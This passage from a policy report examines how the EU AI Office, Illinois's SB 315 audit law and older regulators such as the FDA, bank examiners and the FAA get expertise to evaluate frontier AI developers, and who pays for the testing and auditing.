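2. Necessity: would a less burdensome test provide comparable information?
3. Balancing: is the information worth the burden?

A developer could challenge an excessive demand in the EU's courts, so the office needs to be able to argue that the tests it demands are necessary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, for some safety tests, ten well-chosen questions give almost the same result as a benchmark of several hundred. Where that is true, a demand to run the whole benchmark would be unnecessary. A laboratory trial might count as necessary despite its cost, because no written test can show whether a novice could carry out the work.

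### The €9 million tender

In 2025 the office invited bids for help with testing. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total value as €9,080,000. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots, five for particular risks and one for software to test AI agents.

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announces that FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the work on risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. As a subcontractor, FAR.AI will also test models for harmful manipulation. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the work on sociotechnical risks, which include discrimination and threats to free speech. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports that METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI have contracts on loss of control.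 The subject and timing of these contracts match the tender.

| Lot | Value | Contractors identified |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors |
| Hacking | €2 million | |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | METR, EquiStamp, Epoch AI |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor |
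| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult and Spark |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | |

For each risk, the contractors hold workshops with the office to work out how a model could cause harm and where to set thresholds. They then build new tests that only the Commission can see, adapt public ones, and write a standard procedure for assessing the results. They regularly brief the office on new models, incidents and ways of drawing out a model's abilities. On request, they carry out complex work such as uplift studies or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

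SecureBio will supply ready-made biology tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test (SecureBio, 2026). It will also write new tests for dangers that existing ones miss and measure how well human experts do. The new tests will probably be more useful to the office, because the best models already beat experts on the virology test.

The contracts are small for what they cover. The CBRN and sociotechnical work lasts about three years. If the other lots last as long, the whole tender comes to about €3 million (roughly $3.6 million) a year, which would pay for about eight people at the cost per person that the Institute for Progress calculated for the American centre. The €1.8 million (about $2.1 million) for the CBRN work is only slightly more than Active Site spent on its one laboratory trial. A trial large enough to detect a rise in novices' success from 5% to 10% could cost as much as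 all six lots together. The office can therefore ask for uplift studies under these contracts, but it would need more money for a large laboratory trial.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The office does not have to arrange all outside testing itself. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Meta has not signed. A company that does not sign must show its compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

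Under the Code's safety and security chapter, the developer of a model with systemic risk has independent outsiders evaluate the model and also tests it itself. The outsiders need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and good information security. The developer chooses them and must give them adequate access, information, time and resources.

A developer may do without them in two cases. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. This exception resembles the relative assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes, and it saves scarce testers from repeating work on minor updates. But a developer that tested the new model carelessly could wrongly conclude that it was no more capable than the old one.

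The other exception applies when a developer has looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call, but has failed to appoint any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. An exception like this is necessary because qualified evaluators are scarce, according to Christoph and others, and a strict rule could stop a small developer from releasing anything. But a company could offer evaluators too little time or poor access and then report that nobody suitable was available. To prevent this, the office would have to examine the company's terms and be able to judge whether a competent evaluator would have accepted them.

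The Code also covers models already on the market. Signatories promise to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith.

Under the Code, evaluators test models, whereas the audits Illinois will require from 2028 examine developers. Many of the claims the office receives still come from developers. November's open letter therefore asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

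### Can the office judge the work it buys?

Suppose a developer reports that its model gives novices little help with making a virus. A biologist at the office might notice that the developer ran its tests with the safeguards on, and ask for a version without them. SecureBio could then test that version. If the model scored low, the office would have to decide whether it lacked the skill or SecureBio had failed to draw it out. Contractors can do most of this work, but an office without experts of its own might never ask for the version without safeguards, and would have to accept SecureBio's explanation of the score.

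In-house experts matter even more because the new tests are private and other scientists can't point out a badly written task or a wrong answer. The panel could review some of the tests, but otherwise the office's own staff are the main check on their quality.

The office does have people who can do this. The *Science* paper shows that at least nine of its staff can contribute to serious research on evaluation, though it doesn't show that they could run a difficult test in a few weeks. The office may not have enough of them for every subject. If the safety unit divided 40 people evenly among the tender's five risks, each risk would have eight, including managers. Virkkunen emphasised cybersecurity in her answer, so biology may well have fewer.

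Another difficulty is that there are few evaluators, and some work with both the AI Office and the companies it regulates. METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI with their permission and also holds a contract with the office. SecureBio works with both Anthropic and the office, and EquiStamp appears in two of the lots. METR could one day evaluate a model for its developer under the Code and then be the obvious choice to check that evaluation for the office.

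The office could use Article 92 to give METR access that the developer would otherwise refuse, but METR would still need the developer's goodwill for its other work. The Act requires experts who carry out Article 92 evaluations to be independent of developers. A strict reading of that rule would exclude some of the most experienced people, while a loose one would make the findings easy for a developer to dispute. The office could reduce the problem by giving each evaluation to a contractor that has not recently worked with the developer and having its own staff repeat some of the tests, both of which would be easier with a larger staff.

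### Do pay and hiring rules keep specialists away?

EU institutions normally hire only EU citizens. This rules out most American and British specialists, even though many leading companies and evaluators are in San Francisco and London. The British institute tells applicants it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government deliberately freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, finds it hard to understand why the AI Office is "much less ambitious".

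Pay is also less flexible. The Commission pays contract staff on a fixed scale, so a manager can't match an offer from OpenAI. Staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax and usually receive an allowance if they move from another country, which partly makes up for this. But contract jobs generally last no more than six years, which makes them less attractive to an experienced engineer with other offers. The British institute also pays less than the companies, yet it has hired far more technical staff. This suggests that low pay alone doesn't explain the office's small numbers. Nationality rules, slower hiring and a smaller budget probably matter too.

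Contracts let the EU use people it couldn't easily employ because of the citizenship rule. METR and EquiStamp are American, and the scientific panel includes a researcher from an American non-profit. However, a contractor can take on other clients or leave when the contract ends, and the office may lose much of what the contractor's staff have learned.

The Commission's defenders can point to more than the safety unit. Virkkunen told Parliament that the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had offered access to its Mythos model, also supports the Commission's work. Legal powers also make up for some of the missing staff, because an official can require a developer to hand over results that METR or the British institute would have to negotiate for. The Commission also maintains its dialogues with developers were meant to improve their risk management before it could fine anyone.

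These answers are reasonable for routine supervision, in which developers do most of the testing and officials look for gaps. They are less convincing for an emergency, when the office might have to test a dangerous model within days. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said after the summer's hacking incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The New York Times found in September that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needed. Whether the office can fill the 40 posts planned for 2027 will be better evidence about the hiring rules than its present staff numbers, since it now has powers that should make the work more attractive. If it still can't fill them, a larger budget under the same rules would probably not help much.

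## Drug reviewers, bank examiners and aircraft certifiers: how older regulators got their expertise

Older regulators also faced a shortage of specialists. In the United States, fees from drug companies fund the government's drug reviewers, bank examiners work inside the largest banks, and aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work on new aircraft. These arrangements are decades old, so there is good evidence of what they achieve and how they fail.

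### Drug companies pay for the reviewers

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The FDA's doctors, chemists, statisticians and pharmacologists check the evidence and write their own assessments. Before 1992 the agency had too few of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992* puts the average wait for approval at about 31.3 months in the years before the act. Companies lost sales while they waited, so the research-based drug industry supported the act, which charged it fees to pay for roughly 600 more staff.

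The FDA charges $4,682,003 for a drug application with clinical data in the 2026 fiscal year, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Companies also pay $442,213 a year for each drug on the market that the law covers. The application fee is due on submission, whatever the FDA later decides, but a small business can have its first application fee waived. The FDA pools the money, so no company pays for its own reviewer.

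The next table shows how the programme has grown. The first two rows come from *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The last comes from FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Spending on drug reviews | Share from fees | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
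| 1993 | $136 million | 7% | about 1,300 |
| 2001 | $324 million | 50% | about 2,300 |
| 2025 | $1,759 million | 77% | 5,153 |

Congress did not want fees to replace public money, so the FDA may spend them only if it also spends a minimum amount of tax money on drug reviews. In 2025 that minimum was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million. Fees supply just over half of the whole agency's 2026 budget ($3.6 billion of $7.1 billion), which also covers the regulation of food, medical devices and tobacco, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

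Drug reviews cost about $341,000 per full-time worker in 2025, including rent, contracts and shared services. The Institute for Progress budgeted about $456,000 per person for a full American AI testing centre. AI testers need more computing power and can earn more elsewhere, but the comparison suggests the think tank's estimate was not too low.

### Faster reviews

The median time from application to approval fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 law to 9.9 months after 2012 (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024, *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*). Fees do not explain all of this drop, because Congress and the FDA also created or widened several faster routes to approval. In the later period, 74% of new drugs used a special designation or route, compared with 49% in the earlier one.

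Researchers disagree about how the fees helped. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, review 15 studies of the agency. In one, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that every 100 additional staff cut approval times by 3.3 months, and that it made no difference who paid them. That rate can't have held throughout, because the FDA added about 1,000 staff by 2001, which would have cut 33 months, more than a typical review took at the start. But if Carpenter is right, taxes could have paid for most of the same improvement. Another study, by Olson, estimated that the fee system cut review times by 34% beyond what the extra resources could explain. This is probably because the FDA had promised the industry it would meet deadlines.

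The programme also caused problems inside the agency. GAO found that work on food and medical devices received a smaller share of the budget, partly because the law protected only spending on drug reviews. Reviewers had more work and probably less training, and most kinds of scientist in drug review left at higher rates than their counterparts in other federal health agencies.

### Do the fees bend decisions?

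There is little evidence for the simplest charge against the fees, that companies buy approval. Carpenter found no sign that larger or more politically active companies gained more from the fee system, and Olson found that a company's size and research spending mattered less to review times after fees began. But if fees made the FDA friendlier to the whole industry, every company would benefit, and comparing companies would not show it. Ten of the 15 studies also measured mainly how fast the FDA decided, not how well.

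The deadlines are more worrying. Every five years the FDA and the industry negotiate performance goals in return for the fees, and Congress has generally accepted the result unchanged (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*, 2024). The public has little influence on these talks. The FDA holds separate meetings for patients and consumers, but *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026) found that 45 of the 54 people who attended them in the latest completed round had ties to the drug industry.

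Carpenter argued in 2008 that reviewers rushed to meet the deadlines and missed dangers. After correcting errors that the FDA had pointed out, he reported that 15% of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). That is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few misclassified warnings could noticeably change the result, and Carpenter admitted missing four or five.

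A larger study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-ran the analysis with cleaner data and more control variables and concluded that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Both sides had a position to defend, since Nardinelli was an FDA economist.

Data on safety withdrawals are inconclusive. Companies or the FDA withdrew 3.10% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after, a small difference. GAO found a much bigger rise, from 1.56% to 5.34%, between the first four years of the fee system and the next four, but the FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to support the comparison. The evidence is too weak to show that fees have made drugs more dangerous, but it does suggest that a regulator should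 be more careful about promising deadlines to an industry than about accepting its fees.

The fees also give the industry some leverage, because the FDA's authority to collect them expires on 30 September 2027. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a lapse would risk slower reviews. The Chamber is lobbying for renewal, but it is surely right about the risk, since fees pay for more than three-quarters of the work.

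In AI, the closest equivalent to these fees is Anthropic's payments to Accenture, although Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly. A pooled fee would make assessors more independent, but there are few AI developers to share it, whereas the FDA collected annual fees on about 2,800 products in 2025. If five developers paid 77% of the $84 million cost of a full American testing centre, each would pay about $13 million a year, and losing one of them would cost the centre 15% of its budget. The FDA's timetable would also be too slow for AI testing. The agency aims to decide most standard applications within ten months, and at recent rates the length of task that AI agents can handle would quadruple in that time.

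### Examiners who work inside banks

Banks pay for their supervision too, but they do not choose their supervisors. Each national bank pays the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) a general assessment (OCC, 2025), and the OCC employs the examiners. The Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies and some banks, covers its costs mainly from interest on the securities it owns.

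Examiners work on the premises of the largest banks throughout the year. Federal law lets examiners of a national bank look into all its affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank can't withhold a document on the grounds that it is commercially sensitive. In return, examiners keep most of what they learn confidential, so outsiders rarely find out what they have told a bank to fix.

An outside review for the OCC, led by former OCC official Jonathan Fiechter, recommended moving examiners who had spent more than five years at one bank to a shared office. According to American Banker, the reviewers worried that resident examiners might side with the managers they saw every day, or miss a problem spreading across several banks. In May 2014 the OCC said it would rotate examiners between large banks. Thomas Curry, then head of the agency, wanted "a fresh and broader perspective", according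 to National Mortgage Professional's *OCC to Loosen the Oversight Leash on Big Banks* (2014).

The law also makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they supervised. Under a rule the Office of Thrift Supervision issued for savings banks in 2005, the penalties included a ban of up to five years from working at any insured bank and a fine of up to $250,000. AI evaluators face no comparable restriction on moving to a developer.

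These rules reduce the risk that examiners become too close to the banks they supervise, but do not remove it. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* found that the OCC's records might not show whether a bank had talked its examiners out of a finding. The OCC agreed with one of GAO's recommendations and disagreed with five.

### What happened at Silicon Valley Bank

Even an examiner who spots a problem may fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. In March 2023 depositors rushed to withdraw their money and the bank collapsed. The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review of its own work seven weeks later.

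The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers and directors first for its failure. It also found that its own supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had done too little to make it fix the weaknesses they found. According to American Banker's *Fed's Barr*, supervisors had noted clear cases of mismanagement months before the collapse. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

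The supervisors had enough access and legal power. The review gives a change in the Federal Reserve's own policy as part of the explanation. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, quotes a passage describing a shift in stance that "impeded effective supervision by reducing standards". Michael Barr, who led the review, had taken charge of supervision only in 2022, so this explanation placed much of the blame on his predecessors. The admission about the supervisors is more convincing, because the Federal Reserve had strong reason to avoid making it.

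Anthropic has compared METR's six staff to resident examiners, and their access is similar. But Anthropic can ask METR to leave, and METR has no power to order a remedy. A bank examiner can also measure a bank against rules on capital and cash, whereas there is no agreed limit on how much risk an AI model may pose. Rotating examiners among developers would be difficult too, because there are so few developers and METR already works inside two of them. However, METR can publish its conclusions, so a developer that ignores a warning is more likely to have to explain itself in public.

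### Manufacturers' employees certify aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that each new type of aircraft meets its safety rules. An airliner has far more systems than the agency's engineers can check, so the FAA authorises manufacturers to do part of the work. Their employees examine designs and test results on the FAA's behalf and can approve many of them. The FAA decides which work to delegate and oversees how the manufacturer does it.

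This lets the FAA use engineers who know the aircraft better than anyone, at little public cost. But their employer wants the aircraft certified quickly. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, and fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw them.

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and reported their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

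The staff concluded that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety, and had played down how new it was to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. The employees who worked on the FAA's behalf were not well placed to resist. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

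In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, found that the FAA had understood MCAS too poorly to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The agency also sometimes overruled its own experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. For example, FAA specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables against debris from a broken engine, but managers accepted Boeing's argument for leaving the design alone.

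Critics saw delegation itself as a conflict of interest. Stephen Dickson, the head of the FAA, told Congress that the system was not broken but acknowledged that it could be better, Good Morning America reported. Some evidence supported him, since manufacturers' employees had done such work during years when American airlines had almost no fatal accidents. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over the employees involved. The MAX inquiries provide stronger evidence against delegating work that the regulator can't check than against delegation in general.

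The EU's Code of Practice for AI resembles this system, because developers test their own models and the AI Office checks what they report. But AI developers have no standards comparable to the detailed rules Boeing's employees had for each part of an aircraft.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) points out that the MAX was the 12th version of the 737, so Boeing could apply to amend an existing certificate and had good reason to present the aircraft as familiar. The Code gives AI developers a similar incentive by exempting "similarly safe or safer" models from outside evaluation. Boeing brought out 12 versions in about 50 years, but AI developers release new models every few months, and each time the AI Office would need people who could tell whether the new model was as similar as the developer claimed.

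## Illinois's audit law: who may audit AI developers, and who pays

On 6 July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. No other American state requires this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Private auditors will check what the companies report, whereas the FAA and the EU's AI Office rely on their own officials to do this.

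The bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The technology industry lobbied hard against it, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also make large developers publish their safety frameworks, but neither requires an outside audit. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that it was dropped after months of negotiation and heavy influence from industry.

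### What the auditors will check

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the audit duty to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The training threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

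Each of these developers has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company.

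The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met the law's other duties, such as publishing a report on each new model. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a laboratory trial for any model that scores above 60% on a biology test. The auditor would check the model's score, whether the trial took place, and whether managers considered the result before releasing the model. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the developer set the 60% threshold low enough.

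### Who may audit and what they may see

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accountancy firm could therefore qualify by hiring such experts as subcontractors. Auditors don't need a licence or the state's approval.

To keep audits independent, the law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The audit report must also disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. But the law doesn't define "financial interest", limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer, or make developers change auditors after a few years. It also doesn't require a cooling-off period for people who move between an auditor and a developer.

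The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The law doesn't mention interviews with staff, which may be a serious gap. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, as saying that auditors "need access to people, primarily". The law protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities or their own managers, but it does not list the auditor among those recipients. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, so employees elsewhere might want that protection before they speak freely to an auditor.

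### What the public sees, and the penalties

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why.

The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can request the report, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds. Illinois officials could therefore be in the same position as the British parliamentary committee that asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment. Another clause keeps any unredacted report the state holds confidential, so lawmakers may have expected officials to obtain some.

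A developer that skips its audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, while the EU can fine developers up to 3%. A large developer will probably worry more about bad publicity than about the penalty.

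### Four levels of assurance

SB 315 doesn't specify how thorough an audit must be. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how thorough an audit is. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access | What an audit can establish | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Whether there are obvious dangers or glaring faults, if the company's statements are true | $300,000–$600,000 |
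| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some view of the model's workings, samples of training records, safety documents and staff interviews | Whether the company follows its policies in the areas examined and reports test results fairly | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full white-box access and authority to examine any system, person or decision | Whether the company is concealing major risks, except by very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
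| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Whether the company is deceiving auditors, even with great effort and resources | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company sells a chatbot with strong safeguards while its own staff use a stronger model with fewer restrictions. An AAL-1 audit of the chatbot could be accurate and still miss the company's greatest risk. An AAL-2 audit is more likely to find the second model, because the auditors interview staff and see records of how the company uses its computing power. But they see only samples and assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

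Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers because auditors can already do it and it provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, where a mistaken audit could do more harm. They thought AAL-2 would be practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and ways to protect secrets. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic partly supports this because METR had about the depth of access that AAL-2 requires, but it examined only one question rather than the whole company.

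The lead author, Miles Brundage, has a stake in the subject. He led policy research at OpenAI and later co-founded AVERI, a non-profit that wants every frontier developer to have such audits. He writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the organization will run pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a regular auditor. The proposal's levels are useful even to someone who doubts that audits should be compulsory, because they make it harder for a company to present a three-week test as a full inspection.

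### Which level Illinois would secure

SB 315 does not explicitly require the auditor to test a model, so it guarantees less than AAL-2 and, in one respect, less than AAL-1. An auditor could read a developer's test results, confirm that the right managers signed them, and report that the developer had complied.

The law requires a closer look at the developer's organisation than AAL-1 does. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. The framework also has to cover models that only the developer's staff use, so an auditor can't properly confine the work to one public product.

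A determined auditor could probably reach AAL-2 by arguing that access to models and staff is "reasonably necessary". In the earlier example, the auditor might insist on repeating the biology test to confirm that the model scored below 60%. A developer that disliked this could resist, or hire a less demanding auditor the next year. AAL-3 is out of reach under the usual arrangement, in which the developer pays the auditor, because Brundage and colleagues require the money at that level to come from someone else.

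### How many auditors the law would need

Seven American companies probably meet both of the law's conditions: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Suppose the law covers ten companies, to allow for a few others, and an auditor works 44 weeks a year. If an AAL-2 audit takes eight people 16 weeks, each audit requires 128 person-weeks of work, or 2.9 full-time staff for a year.

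| Type of audit | Assumed team | Full-time staff per developer | Staff for ten developers | Cost for ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 5 people for 8 weeks | 0.9 | 9 | $4.1 million |
| AAL-2 | 8 people for 16 weeks | 2.9 | 29 | $13.3 million |
| AAL-3 | 12 people all year | 12 | 120 | $54.7 million |

The costs are based on the Institute for Progress's figure of about $456,000 a year per person. The team sizes are assumptions, but the resulting costs per audit are consistent with Brundage and colleagues' estimates.

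Computing could add about 30% to the cost of an AAL-2 audit if the bill were similar to METR's for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used roughly $400,000 of credits in that investigation. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, so METR had to use AI to read them. AI tools can save auditors time, but someone still has to check that the tools haven't missed or misreported anything.

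In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on this kind of assessment. If the number was 300 and governments employed half of them, supplying 29 auditors would take about a fifth of the other 150. That seems manageable, though many of them already work inside developers or for the EU.

The shortage would be worse at busy times. If all ten developers wanted their AAL-2 audits in the same four months, they would need 80 people at once, more than half of the 150. Chiodo also thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role, which would require much larger teams. AAL-3 audits would take 120 of the 150. The law therefore looks feasible at the lower levels, but the number of auditors would have to grow quickly to support the higher ones. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*,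 the 2028 start gave auditors about a year and a half to prepare.

### Who could do the work

Non-profits such as METR have the most relevant experience but few staff. SB 315 allows developers to pay their auditors but doesn't require it, so METR could keep refusing developers' money and audit them for free if donors covered the cost.

Large accountancy and consulting firms know how to examine internal controls and can assign hundreds of people, but they would need to hire or subcontract specialists in AI safety. Many also sell other services to technology companies. Accenture, for example, could audit Anthropic under the law only after showing that its paid work inside the company did not give it a financial interest there.

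Start-ups that test AI models have the technical skills, but could easily become dependent on one client. Under rules for auditors in other fields, a client counts as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A specialist firm with no other income and equal fees from each client would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%. If the law covers only ten developers, at most one such firm could meet that limit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI may need a higher threshold. They also suggest training academic researchers to do some of the work, which would help because universities have many people with the right technical skills who don't work for a developer.

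Fathom, a non-profit that helps fund AVERI, wants governments to license private verifiers. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes that governments set safety standards based on outcomes and that licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies would choose whether to take part, and those that passed would get a trusted label and more legal certainty. Unlike an Illinois auditor, a verifier would check a company against a public standard instead of the company's own promises. A government could withdraw a careless verifier's licence.

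But a company with poor safety practices could stay out. Verifiers that compete for customers would also have a reason to be lenient, unless officials inspected their work closely. Licensing alone would not ease the shortage of auditors, because it doesn't train new ones.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, licensed verifiers would judge whether companies' frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, according to Fortune. The draft Great American AI Act would also license verifiers, and Virginia has ordered a study of the approach, according to DLA Piper (2026). If Congress passed an equivalent audit requirement, Illinois could let developers comply with the federal rules instead of its own.

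### Enron and its auditor

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm stood to lose $52 million if it upset its client. Andersen also had to audit arrangements that its own consultants had helped design.

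SB 315 might not have prevented this. The law clearly forbids auditors from owning part of the company they audit or earning more for a favourable audit, but Andersen's conflict was its $27 million consulting contract with Enron. A court could decide that such a contract is a "financial interest", but the law would be stronger if it explicitly covered consulting. After Enron, Congress restricted consulting by auditors and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect their work. Illinois has no such body for AI auditors, though it does require the lead auditor to sign the report, which research on financial auditing has found to improve results.

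### Other ways to pay

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. Two contributions at the low end of that range would more than cover AAL-2 audits for all ten developers. The fund would also rotate assessors so that none spent too long with one company.

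The fund would have removed Andersen's fear of losing the audit, but not its consulting income, so the plan would also need a ban on consulting. Because the plan is voluntary, companies could also threaten to stop contributing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. This body would add government oversight, but companies could still choose whether to pay its fee.

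A compulsory levy would solve that problem. Illinois already charges large developers to cover the state's cost of administering SB 315, so lawmakers could extend the charge to pay for the audits and let the state choose the auditors. The FDA has charged drug companies fees for decades, so regulators can sustain such a system, though the industry may gain influence over the regulator's deadlines.

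Philanthropy avoids payments from the audited company but provides less money. AVERI raised $7.5 million for its launch, according to The Decoder. That would pay for about five AAL-2 audits if AVERI spent it on nothing else. Some of the money came from employees of AI companies. AVERI says that these donors were not executives and that no donor provided most of its funding. METR refuses donations from such employees, which is a safer policy for an auditor.

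Public money is more stable if lawmakers keep providing it. The US centre's whole $10 million budget, however, would not cover ten AAL-2 audits.

| Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Would it have removed Andersen's conflict? | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, as in Illinois | The developer | No | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| A voluntary pooled fund | The fund | Mostly, with a ban on consulting | Companies can leave |
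| A compulsory levy | The state or an independent body | Mostly, with a ban on consulting | The industry may influence the body |
| Philanthropists | The donor or the auditor | Yes, if the auditor takes no other money from the company | Too little money, which donors can withdraw |
| Taxpayers | The government | Yes, if officials do the audit or consulting is banned | Political pressure and budget cuts |

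Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay for audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This could work for ordinary losses, such as a model deleting a customer's files. It is less promising for the catastrophes that SB 315 covers, because insurers may refuse to cover losses that large.

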